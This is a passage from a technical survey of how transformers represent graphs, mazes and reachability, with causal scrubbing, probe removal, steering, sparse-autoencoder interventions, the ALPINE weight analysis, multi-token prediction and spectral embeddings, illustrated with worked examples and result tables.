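recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)
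```

When Brinkmann and colleagues used the method on their tree-searching model, they set L_random to the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. For a choice among 16 nodes, that loss is ln 16, or 2.77. If the intact model has a loss of 0.05 and the scrubbed model 0.32, the explanation recovers 90% of the performance. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* instead uses the loss after shuffling the correct labels, which is higher because the model then gives high probability to wrong answers. With a baseline of 8, the same two losses would give 97%, so percentages from the two versions are not comparable.

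The test can be hard to pass. Redwood Research tried it on induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the current token the last time it appeared. A simple account of how they work recovered only 35% of a small model's performance, and several amendments raised this to 86%.

A high causal scrubbing score still does not prove the hypothesis, because the method cannot distinguish two variables that always agree on the data. In a tree, for example, "the next node on the path to the target" and "the child from which the target is reachable" are always the same node, so they could differ only in graphs with several routes. The loss is also an average, so swaps that lower it on some prompts can hide swaps that raise it on others.

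### Removing what the probe found

If a model needs a piece of information, deleting it should damage the output. The usual method takes the probe's weight vector, scales it to unit length and subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

```
h′ = h − (h · w) w
```

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) applied this test to small transformers trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). The nesting forms a tree, and probes could read depth in the tree and distance between brackets from the residual stream. Removing the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. The researchers then blocked attention from each closing bracket to the most recent unclosed one, whose type the closing bracket must match. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with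 1.4 when they blocked a random attention link. They concluded that the models use the attention link and that the depth and distance directions are not necessary.

Jiang found a flaw in this kind of removal test. After removing a probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the altered hidden states, and it recovered the original accuracy. For a transformer tracking bracket depth, the score was 1.000 both before and after removal. This happens because the hidden states store the same information redundantly. Suppose a model writes a yes-or-no fact y into two coordinates, h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it also uses the first coordinate, but doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y is still present in the second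 coordinate.

A stricter test, iterative nullspace projection, removes the direction a linear probe finds, refits the probe, removes the new direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Removing dozens of directions can harm a model whatever they encode, so Jiang compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. The table shows results for his four-layer transformers with 128-dimensional hidden states. A relative drop of 0 means no harm, and 1 means accuracy fell to chance.

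| What the model tracks | Drop, 32 probe directions | Drop, 32 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Whether the number of ones so far is odd | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| The combined effect of a series of permutations | 0.49 | 0.00 |

On the last two tasks, removing a single direction had caused a drop of at most 4.9% in any architecture. When Jiang kept removing directions, reaching an average of 96, the transformer's drops on those tasks rose to 0.95 and 0.97, while removing random subspaces of the same size caused drops of at most 0.04.

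These figures don't refute Sharma and colleagues, whose models had to output brackets, because Jiang trained his models to output the depth itself. But they mean that a near-zero drop from one direction is weak evidence that a model doesn't use depth. Sharma and colleagues' further interventions also suggest that depth and distance help compute where attention goes.

Iterative removal is also limited because it erases only what a linear probe can read, and a model could still encode the fact nonlinearly. Large models store facts more redundantly, too. In 768-dimensional pretrained models, Jiang's probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before he had removed 256 directions. In one small Mamba model, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, the removal succeeded and the model still solved the task, which is the clearest kind of evidence that a model doesn't need a decodable fact at a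 given layer.

### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of removing one:

```
h′ = h + αv
```

The number α sets the strength. The direction v can be a probe's weight vector or the difference between hidden states with and without some property. If v encodes "2 reaches 4", adding it should make the model move towards 2 even in a graph where 4 cannot be reached from 2.

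Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, steered the roles of people in a family tree. Their prompts stated two relations, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They recorded the hidden states for one name in two roles and subtracted one from the other. If a hidden state is roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for the role, adding this difference to one person's states and subtracting it from another's should swap their places in the tree. The models' answers matched this prediction.

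A success like this shows that a direction can control the output in a specific way, but not that the model needs the direction. A large α can also push the hidden state outside its natural range, where results can be misleading. Adding random vectors of the same length helps test whether the size of the push alone explains the effect.

### Reading a maze from one vector

A maze on a grid is a graph whose nodes are the cells and whose edges are the openings between neighbouring cells. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-style models on mazes written as text. Each prompt lists the openings in random order as pairs of coordinates, then gives the start and the target. After a path-start token, the model must output the cells of the shortest path. Each coordinate is a single token, and the input does not specify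 which coordinates are adjacent.

Their best model had about 9.6 million parameters. On new 6×6 mazes, it produced exactly the right path 82.4% of the time. Its path reached the target in 99.2% of mazes but respected the walls in only 84.0%, so in at least 15% it reached the target by a path that violated them.

The probes were applied to the hidden state at the path-start token because attention there can draw on the complete maze. A separate linear probe for each cell and each of the four directions predicted whether a wall was there. A 6×6 maze needs 144 of these probes per layer, and together they reconstruct its adjacency matrix from a single vector. Accuracy was highest at layer 2 and declined in later layers. Of the five models whose probes passed 90% accuracy, four peaked at layer 2 and one at layer 3. Models that solved mazes poorly often had their best layer later, and their probes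 never passed 80%.

Some of that accuracy requires no information about the particular maze. The outer walls are always present, so 24 of the 144 probes can be right by default. If the maze is a tree, 35 of its 60 inner boundaries are open, and each is probed from both sides, so answering "wall" at the edge and "open" everywhere else gets 94 of 144 right, or 65%. A score above 90% far exceeds this, but at 90% about 14 answers per maze are wrong, and one wrong wall can change the route.

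The study also found an attention head that the researchers call an adjacency head. From the current cell of the path, it attends mostly to cells one step away through an opening, not simply to cells that are close on the grid. The researchers found it in a smaller model trained on mazes without forks. Probes did not find a clear linear map of the maze in that model, so a model can evidently pick out neighbours without encoding the whole maze in one vector that a linear probe can read.

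During training, the best model's maps became easier to decode at about the same time as its paths improved. This fits the idea that the model uses the maps, but something else could have improved both. Ivanitskiy and colleagues left interventions to later work.

### Sparse autoencoders

The follow-up study needed a different way to find the edges, because earlier attempts to intervene along probe directions had met with little success. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

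```
f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i
```

Each number f_i is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the residual stream. The first term of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction ĥ. The second penalises active features, so most are zero for any given input. The autoencoder has more features than the hidden state has dimensions, because networks seem to fit in extra features by letting their directions overlap. Spies and colleagues' models had 512 dimensions and their autoencoders had four times as many features, of which roughly 20 to 30 were active at a time. Replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions left the models' behaviour unchanged.

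The autoencoder is trained without labels, so researchers must still work out what each feature means. Comparing the average features of mazes with and without a given connection worked only in some cases, because adding a connection can also change the path and its associated features. The researchers therefore trained a decision tree for each connection. The tree used the features at the semicolon ending each list entry to predict whether the entry was that connection. The features it relied on became the candidates for representing that connection.

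Spies and colleagues studied two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which differ mainly in how they represent token positions. Stan has a learned vector for each position and solved 96.6% of mazes. Terry uses rotary embeddings, which encode positions by rotating the queries and keys, and solved 94.3%. In Terry, a single feature encoded each connection. Stan used two features, one specific to the connection and one that was active at semicolons in general. The researchers think this use of two features explains the earlier failures, because pushing along a probe's direction in such a model would also disturb the general semicolon feature.

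The attention patterns supported the same account. In both models, first-layer heads at each semicolon attended to the tokens one and three positions back, which are the two coordinates of the connection just listed. Two of Stan's heads divided the grid like a chessboard, one attending mainly to the "white" cells and the other to the "black". Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so the two heads together collect both ends of every edge. Replacing a head's output with its average over mazes without the connection changed the corresponding features.

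Even a well-chosen feature may have little or no effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by their influence on the language model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

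### Switching connections on and off

Spies and colleagues tried to add a connection to Stan's or Terry's internal representation of a maze by setting the connection's feature, at every semicolon in the prompt, to the highest value they had observed. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They tested each connection on 200 mazes and counted a success when the model produced the right path for the altered maze. In one example, they left the prompt unchanged but activated the feature for an opening where the maze had a wall, and Terry's path went through that wall.

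Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But adding is also a stronger intervention, because it writes a strong signal at dozens of positions, while removing deletes one from the single semicolon where the feature was active. After a removal, the connection's two coordinates are still in the prompt, where later layers may be able to read them. A removal can therefore fail because the information survives elsewhere, which was Jiang's objection.

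Stan's results are weak evidence about the asymmetry between adding and removing connections. Additions worked in 35% of cases and removals in none, but the removal test starts from a prompt with one more connection than any in Stan's training data. Stan cannot handle prompts that long, so it failed regardless of whether the removal worked.

Stan failed when the extra connection came in the text, but it sometimes found the right path when the researchers switched on the connection's feature instead, even though more connections were then active than in any training maze. Part of its path-finding therefore generalises to larger maps, and the failure comes from reading the longer list of connections in the text.

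These interventions provide evidence that the 2023 probes could not, that the models use encoded edges. However, Spies and colleagues changed single edges at the semicolons after the first layer, while Ivanitskiy and colleagues decoded the whole maze from the path-start token, so the map at that token could still be an unused by-product. The interventions also don't show how the models get from edges to a path, because a search over the maze and a cruder rule, such as preferring openings that lead towards the target, would both respond to a new connection. Setting a feature to its maximum at every semicolon also creates hidden states that no real maze produces, which may exaggerate or distort the feature's normal role.

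### Maze maps in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models have learned from ordinary text, not from millions of mazes, and tests published in 2026 disagree about whether they build a usable map. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four commercial models the same mazes in two formats: a list of connections, and a grid of characters with symbols for walls and open cells. With instructions to reason step by step, the models got these percentages exactly right:

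| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, grid | 9×9, list | 9×9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a robust map would do about equally well in both formats. But a model that could use a map and had trouble extracting one from rows of characters would also be expected to show the drop. Good results don't require an internal map either. Without the instruction to reason, Gemini scored 8% on 5×5 lists and Claude scored zero, so the successes depended heavily on written steps. When the researchers repeated a question about distances in the same prompt, Gemini wrote out its search of the maze a second time. The researchers examined only behaviour, not hidden states, and models newer than these four may do better.

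*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid. Each probe took a hidden state and a cell's coordinates and predicted whether the cell held a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. Applying a probe to every cell produced a map, which was less accurate for larger grids. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 1,024 units. If the coordinates enter the linear probe as two plain numbers, the hidden state shifts the score for "wall", or for any other content, by the same amount in every cell, so the probe cannot represent an arbitrary wall layout for each maze. The larger probe can, but it may compute part of the map itself rather than read it from the hidden state.

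Interventions give better evidence that a model uses the information a probe decodes. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), models followed written instructions for moving through space. Patching in hidden states from a different spatial situation shifted their answers towards the path that fitted that situation, most strongly at layers 14 to 18. Removing spatial features found by a sparse autoencoder cut accuracy by 14.5% on this task and by 29% on questions about orientation, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect.

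The models may use something closer to a list of edges than to a map. Qin and colleagues tested this on family trees and other simple relations, in models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They replaced the hidden states for "Beth" in a prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol with those for "Eve" from a prompt about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The models then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, and Carol were still Alice's granddaughter. Further experiments indicated that the models mostly stored the relations as separate pairs and joined them only when a question required it, rather than placing everyone in a common coordinate system in advance. A probe for "grandmother" applied before the question could therefore fail on a model that answers the question correctly.

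## Adjacency and observed reachability in the weights of a path-finding model

If a small model has memorised one fixed graph, researchers can look for the graph in the weight matrices instead of training a probe on hidden states. In *ALPINE*, Wang and colleagues did this, mostly with one-layer transformers. The trained weights held the graph's edges, but they held reachability only for pairs of nodes that had occurred in a particular way in the training paths. *ALPINE* concluded that transformers cannot identify reachability through transitivity. Later work supports the finding about the weights but shows that this conclusion is too broad.

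### Paths as token sequences

Each training sequence has the form

```
s t s a b c t
```

with the source s, the target t and then the path, followed by a token that ends the line. In a test, the model gets only the source and the target and must write the rest. Any valid path counts as correct, whether or not it is the shortest.

Wang and colleagues compare the model with a handcrafted algorithm that applies the rule from the first section. The algorithm uses A and R to find the neighbours that can reach the target, then moves to one of them at random. With complete matrices, it never enters a dead end. Each choice depends only on the current node and the target, so the model can ignore the rest of the path.

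### How one layer can hold both matrices

Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can follow this algorithm on any graph, with an error probability as small as one likes. For n nodes, their construction uses vectors with n + 2 coordinates: one per node, one for the end of the line, and one that marks the second position, where the target is. Without layer normalisation, it works as follows:

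1. The query and key matrices respond only to the mark, so attention puts almost all its weight on the target.
2. The value matrix contains R multiplied by a large number c. Attention therefore adds c to the coordinate of every node that can reach the target.
3. The current node can reach the target too, so its coordinate is now c + 1, while no other coordinate exceeds c. The feed-forward part subtracts c from each coordinate and sets negative results to zero, which leaves a single one at the current node.
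4. The second feed-forward matrix contains c times A, so it turns that vector into c times the current node's row of A.

A node scores c if it can reach the target and another c if there is an edge to it from the current node. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. On the way from node 1 to node 4 in the five-node graph, with c = 10, node 2 scores 20, node 1 scores 11 and the others score 10 each. Node 2 therefore gets a probability of 99.97%.

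One layer is enough here because the graph is in the weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that when the graph is listed in the prompt instead, a one-layer model needs a size proportional to the number of edges just to look up a node's only outgoing edge. Size here means heads times width times numerical precision. With two layers, a size only slightly more than proportional to the number of nodes is enough for a full depth-first search.

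### Why only observed pairs gain weight

The construction shows what weights could do the job, not what weights training finds. To study training, Wang and colleagues simplify the model further. They fix attention on the target, remove layer normalisation, use one-hot vectors for the nodes and replace the feed-forward part with a single matrix W^M. With W^V as the attention value matrix, the probability of the next node k is

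```
score(k)    = W^M[current, k] + W^V[target, k]
P(next = k) = exp(score(k)) / Σ_l exp(score(l))
```

W^M has the same layout as A. W^V has a row for each target, so it corresponds to R with rows and columns swapped. For example, W^V[4,2] is the entry for "2 reaches 4". A node gets a high probability when its entries in both W^M and W^V are high, much as the algorithm requires both an edge and a route to the target.

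Let N(i,j,k) be the number of times in the training data that the current node is i, the target is j and the next node is k. Let N(i,j) be the total over all k. The gradient of the training loss for an entry of W^V is

```
∂L/∂W^V[j,k] = Σ_i N(i,j) · P(next = k | i,j)  −  Σ_i N(i,j,k)
```

The first sum is the number of times the model's current probabilities predict k as the next node on paths to j. The second is the number of times k actually comes next. Gradient descent lowers a weight when its gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative.

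If the data contain paths to j but k never comes next on any of them, the second sum is zero and the gradient is always positive, so the weight keeps falling. If k comes next on some of those paths, the gradient turns negative once the weight is low enough, which stops the fall. The same reasoning applies to W^M, with the sums taken over targets. Training therefore separates the weights for edges in the data from the other weights in W^M, and the weights for observed reachable pairs from the other weights in W^V.

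Reachability from k to t counts as observed only if k comes after the source on a training path whose target is t. The source doesn't count because the model never has to choose it as a next step. The sequence 1 4 1 2 3 4 (source 1, target 4, then the path) shows that 2 reaches 3, but it leaves the row for target 3 unchanged because its target is 4.

### A missing entry on the five-node graph

Consider a model trained on three sequences:

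```
1 3 1 2 3
2 4 2 3 4
1 5 1 5
```

Together they contain all four edges, 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 1→5. They record that node 3 is reachable from 2 and 3, node 4 from 3 and 4, and node 5 from itself. Going from 1 to 4 requires the fact that 2 reaches 4. The second sequence goes from 2 to 4, but the data do not record this pair because 2 is the sequence's source.

At the start of training, every weight is zero and each of the five nodes has a probability of 0.2 (leaving out the end-of-line token). Two training steps have node 4 as their target, one from node 2 and one from node 3. The gradient for W^V[4,3] is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the first update raises this weight. The gradients for W^V[4,2] and W^V[4,5] are both 0.4, so the update lowers these two weights equally, even though node 2 can reach node 4 and node 5 can't.

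Suppose that training ends with +3 for every recorded entry and −3 for the rest. From node 1 with target 4, the model then gives these probabilities:

| Next node | W^M[1, k] | W^V[4, k] | Score | Probability | Probability if W^V[4,2] were +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −6 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 25.0% | 99.3% |
| 3 | −3 | +3 | 0 | 25.0% | 0.2% |
| 4 | −3 | +3 | 0 | 25.0% | 0.2% |
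| 5 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 25.0% | 0.2% |

Only node 2 is correct, because nodes 3 and 4 have no edge from node 1 and node 5 is a dead end. Yet the same weights give the correct node more than 99% probability at every step of the training paths, so the problem doesn't show up in the training loss.

Correcting the one missing entry would raise the total loss slightly, from about 0.015 to 0.020, because it would make node 2 a little more likely as a wrong step from nodes 2 and 3. No training step starts at 1 with target 4, so nothing would offset the increase. Wang and colleagues attribute the limitation to next-token training, under which learning unobserved reachability increases the loss.

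### What the trained weights contained

To check the theory, Wang and colleagues trained the simplified model on three datasets from one ten-node graph. The first contained only single-edge paths, the second added 20% of the longer paths, and the third contained every path. All three datasets contained the same edges, and W^M matched the adjacency matrix each time. W^V differed across the datasets, matching the reachability observed in each. Since the graph was the same throughout, the differences in W^V must come from the training paths.

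The next experiments used ordinary transformers with one to six layers, one to six heads and 120-dimensional embeddings, trained on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Accuracy tended to fall as the graphs grew. More heads made little difference, and more layers helped slightly at most. Embedding size seems to matter more, because a 120-dimensional model has to compress a 500-by-500 table for the largest graphs.

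When predicting the next node, the one-layer models put almost all of their attention on the second token, the target, as the theory assumes. This pattern was clearest for graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, where the models were also most accurate.

An ordinary transformer has no separate W^M and W^V in the simplified sense, so they have to be reconstructed from its weights. The reconstruction of W^M passes each node's embedding through the feed-forward part, adds the embedding itself and applies the output matrix, which gives a row of scores for each current node. The reconstruction of W^V passes the embedding through the value matrix first, which gives a row for each target. Both assume that the feed-forward part treats the current node and the target separately, which is only approximately true. The cosine similarity between the real output and the sum of the separate outputs was 0.93 (an angle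 of about 22 degrees) at 100 nodes and 0.87 (about 30 degrees) at 400.

At 100 nodes, the large entries of the first matrix matched the real edges exactly. With more nodes than dimensions, the match was less exact, but almost all edges still had large entries. In the second matrix, observed reachable pairs had high average weights. Pairs that were reachable but unobserved had almost the same average as pairs with no path. The researchers report this comparison only for 100 and 200 nodes, because the larger models approximated reachability too poorly.

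The gap also affected accuracy. Wang and colleagues sort test pairs by degree, which here has nothing to do with the number of edges at a node:

- **Degree 0:** the data record the source itself as reaching the target.
- **Degree 1:** they do not, but they record one of its out-neighbours as reaching it.
- **Degree 2:** the closest recorded node is two steps from the source.
- **Degree 3 or more:** it is further away.

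In the worked example, going from 1 to 4 has degree 2, because 3 is the closest node recorded as reaching 4. At least one next node has high entries in both matrices at degrees 0 and 1, but none does at degree 2 and above, where accuracy was much lower in most configurations, including those with six layers and six heads.

The weights showed similar patterns in models trained on Blocksworld, a planning benchmark in which one moves coloured blocks between stacks. With four blocks it has 73 possible states, which serve as the nodes. The models trained on 80% of the pairs of states and reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest, and the reconstructed adjacency matrix was almost perfect. Any state can reach any other, but 24 of them never appeared partway along a training path, and their columns in the reachability matrix had visibly lower weights. There are also 24 ways to pile four blocks into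 a single tower, and a path without repeats can start or end at a tower but can't pass through one, because the only move from a tower is to take off the top block. The evaluation did not test transitivity, however, because no test pair had degree 2 or more.

### Weights and hidden states

These matrices come from the model's own weights, so they can't be the result of a probe memorising the graph. But they come almost entirely from one-layer models and don't show what intermediate hidden states encode. For deeper models, Wang and colleagues report accuracy by degree without reconstructing the matrices. A six-layer model could combine edges in its middle layers and encode reachability there that no single weight matrix contains. Its low accuracy at degree 2 makes it unlikely that it does this completely, but doesn't show what its hidden states encode.

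In a one-layer model, a weight entry that contributes directly to a score is more likely to affect the output than a fact decoded from an early layer of a deep network. A direct test would raise one unobserved entry in a trained model, as in the worked example, and check whether the model's output path changed. The published comparisons instead average over many entries.

### What next-token training leaves open

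The claim that unobserved reachability raises the loss depends on the simplified model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, analyses a more general case. It assumes only that the next-node scores depend on the current node and the target. The model with the lowest loss then reproduces the observed next-node frequencies for every pair of current node and target in the training data. For pairs absent from the data, the output does not affect the loss.

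The model never sees node 1 with target 4 in training, so its prediction there doesn't affect the loss. In the simplified model, correcting that prediction raises the loss only because W^V[4,2] also affects the scores at nodes 2 and 3. A model that shares weights between nodes differently might get the unseen combination right without raising the loss.

The 2025 study also trained one-layer models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own paths and receives rewards. One method was Q-learning, which treats the score of a step as an estimate of future reward. It moves each score towards the immediate reward plus the highest score available at the next node. Reaching the target earned 1, and a step along a non-existent edge cost 1. If training keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node, the scores converge to

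```
score(k) = A[current, k] + R[k, target] − 1
```

The score is 1 for a correct next node, 0 for a node that satisfies only one of the two conditions, and −1 for a node that satisfies neither. Information about reachability travels backwards. For example, once the step from node 2 to node 3 has a high score for target 4, the step from node 1 to node 2 also gains a high score for that target.

For the simplified transformer, the proof shows that W^M and W^V together come to hold the complete A and R, up to constants that cancel in the sum. The architecture can therefore learn and store transitive reachability. But the theorem assumes that the model tries every combination, so it describes learning from experience, not deduction from a fixed set of paths.

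In experiments on a 100-node graph, with about a fifth of the node pairs used for training, Q-learning did significantly better on unseen pairs than policy gradient, the more common approach, which makes successful paths more likely. But when Q-learning received a reward only for complete correct paths, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

### Predicting two steps ahead

Another way to change the training signal is multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several future tokens at once. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, applied it to the path-finding task. They added a transfer layer, a matrix W^T that converts scores for the next node into scores for the node after it:

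```
score₂(k) = Σ_m (W^M[current, m] + W^V[target, m]) · W^T[m, k]
```

The transfer layer is there only for training. In tests, the model still writes one node at a time from its ordinary scores.

If the model predicts the next node well, W^T can reduce the second-step error by learning the graph's edges, so it tends towards the adjacency matrix. W^T then changes what W^V learns. Suppose the example graph also had nodes 6 and 7, with edges 6→7 and 7→3, and the training data included 6 4 6 7 3 4. From node 6, the node two steps ahead is 3. Both 7 and 2 have edges to 3, so training can make 3 more likely by raising the scores of both. This raises W^V[4,2], the entry missing from the worked example, even though node 2 is not on the new path.

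The same update raises W^M[6,2], even though no edge leads from 6 to 2. Zhong, Liao and colleagues found such spurious edges in the weights, but they were weak. In a simplified 100-node model, real edges had an average weight of 2.57 in W^M, while the spurious edges that the second-step loss could introduce averaged 0.13. In W^V, observed reachable pairs averaged 0.89, reachable but unobserved pairs 0.31, and unreachable pairs −1.21. Unlike in *ALPINE*, the unobserved pairs were not close to the unreachable ones.

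The gains in accuracy were smaller. The table gives percentages for random 100-node graphs without cycles, where the training data contained every edge but only 10% of the reachable pairs. Injection means the transfer layer also received the true next node during training.

| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
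| Two tokens, separate output heads | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Two tokens, linear transfer layer, injection | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 |
| Three tokens, six-layer transfer layer, injection | 93.6 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 45.2 |

Even the best of these models failed on more than half of the pairs of degree 3 or more. Where a graph offers many routes, a neighbour chosen without any information about the target will often lead there anyway, so the baseline of 63.8% at degree 2 doesn't mean that next-token training had taught the model most of the missing relations.

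Model capacity also limits two-token training. On graphs of 300 nodes with 120-dimensional embeddings, it scored 50.1% at degree 2, below the 56.2% of next-token training. With 320 dimensions, it scored 57.5%, slightly above the 55.9% of next-token training, and injection raised its score to 65.3%.

The theory behind the method gives the direction of each contribution to the gradient, but the contributions can cancel. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, describe the analysis as largely qualitative. Their own experiments used graphs given in the prompt. On star-shaped graphs with two arms, two-token training reached 100% accuracy, while next-token training stayed at 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing the arm.

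### Connectivity in grids and chains

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) gave a simpler task to models that had also memorised a fixed graph. Given a pair of nodes, the model had to say whether a path leads from the first to the second. The training data contained almost every pair with its answer. The test pairs included reachable pairs at least two steps apart, the same pairs reversed, and pairs with no path in either direction.

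Four-layer transformers became almost perfect on two-dimensional grids, where every edge goes one step along one axis. In such a graph, u reaches v exactly when none of v's coordinates is smaller than u's. The five-node example also fits this definition, with node 1 at (0,0), 2 at (1,0), 3 at (2,0), 4 at (3,0) and 5 at (0,1). Comparing coordinates shows that 1 reaches 4 and that neither 2 nor 5 reaches the other. A model that learned these positions from other pairs would get the pair (1,4) right without having seen it.

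Graphs made of ten separate chains were harder. Test accuracy stayed near 60% with 50 nodes and near 80% with 100. Answering "no" every time would have scored at least 67%, because at least two thirds of the test pairs had no path. A larger model did not help. But accuracy came close to 100% with 200 nodes or more, so the models can learn connectivity on separate chains if the chains are long enough.

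Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains lack a simple low-dimensional layout. Two coordinates are in fact enough for any number of chains. For a→b→c and d→e→f, one layout is

```
a (1,4)   b (2,5)   c (3,6)
d (4,1)   e (5,2)   f (6,3)
```

Both coordinates increase along each chain, and moving from one chain to the other always raises one coordinate and lowers the other. The number of dimensions therefore cannot explain the failure, although such a layout may still be hard to find in training.

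The amount of data, which Roy and Saparov also mention, is a better explanation. Ten chains of five nodes have only 100 reachable pairs, 60 of them more than one step apart, and the test set removes up to 40 of those 60. Ten chains of twenty nodes have 1,900 reachable pairs, so the same test set removes about 2%.

This task is also easier than the one in *ALPINE*. The models saw most of R during training, including many distant pairs, and had to fill in scattered gaps. A model can do that without deriving reachability from edges.

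### Learning an order from neighbours alone

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers to compare adjacent items in a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items, then tested them on all the other pairs. The models learned to order these pairs too, which amounts to deriving R from A on a single chain.

At the same time, the items' embeddings arranged themselves along a line. With 15 items, the position on the line had a correlation of 0.96 with the true rank. If s_i is the position of item i, training on neighbours pushes each difference s_{i+1} − s_i above some margin γ. Adding up the differences gives

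```
s_j − s_i ≥ (j − i) · γ
```

so the distant comparisons come out right without any training examples. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) gives a similar explanation: keeping the weights small favours a single consistent ranking over a separate memory for each pair. The entries of W^V in the simplified path-finding model have no such link. Raising W^V[4,3] and W^V[3,2] does nothing to raise W^V[4,2].

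The result required weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated with further training. Singh reports the models at the point in training when that accuracy was highest, so the figures show their best performance on distant pairs rather than their performance at the end of training.

A single order is also a special case, because one of any two items always comes first. In the five-node graph, neither 2 nor 5 can reach the other, and a single order cannot represent both this and the four edges. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) uses a task with several separate chains, so some pairs are unrelated. The model trains on short distances and must answer for longer ones.

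The order experiment and the success of models that memorised a star-shaped graph both contradict the claim that transformers cannot learn reachability through transitivity. The limit in *ALPINE* applies to next-token training on paths when each reachable pair has its own entry in the weights. A model that stores nodes as positions does not have to learn each pair separately.

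## Graphs stored as distances between node vectors

An edge table gives every node an unrelated vector and keeps the edges in a separate matrix W. Geometric memory, the alternative from the first section, does without the matrix. If φ(u) is the vector of node u, the simplest versions of the two score v as the next node after u like this:

```
edge table:        score(u,v) = φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v)
geometric memory:  score(u,v) = φ(u) · φ(v)
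```

Without W, the vectors have to encode the edges, so training must make the vectors of neighbouring nodes similar. A good arrangement of the vectors also places nodes a few steps apart fairly close together, so the score of two nodes that never occurred together in training can still carry information about the graph.

### Spectral embedding

Graph theory has a standard way to compute such a layout. For an undirected graph, the Laplacian is L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of edges at each node. If every node i gets a number x_i, then

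```
xᵀLx = Σ (x_i − x_j)²   over all edges i–j
```

The sum is small when neighbours get similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L, which L only rescales, give the best assignments in order. The first gives every node the same number, which is useless. In a connected graph, the second (the Fiedler vector) has the smallest sum of any assignment of the same length that averages zero. For the line 1–2–3–4, the eigenvectors are:

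| Eigenvalue | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.41 | 0.27 | −0.65 | 0.65 | −0.27 |

The second eigenvector puts the nodes in order. Its normalised Dirichlet energy, the measure from the section on probes, is 0.146, which is the lowest possible for this graph and slightly below the 0.15 for evenly spaced nodes.

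A spectral embedding uses a node's entries in the first few eigenvectors after the constant one as its coordinates. Adding coordinates can make the distances reflect the graph less well. With the second eigenvector alone, node 1 is closest to node 2 and furthest from node 4. With the second and third weighted equally, node 1 is closer to node 4 (1.31) than to node 3 (1.36). With all of them weighted equally, every pair of nodes is √2 apart, like the unrelated vectors of an edge table. The layout shows the graph's overall shape only if the eigenvectors with low eigenvalues dominate. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026), which compares ways of turning graphs into input for transformers, places adjacency and spectral encodings on a range from local connections to global shape.

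### Path-star graphs learned in the weights

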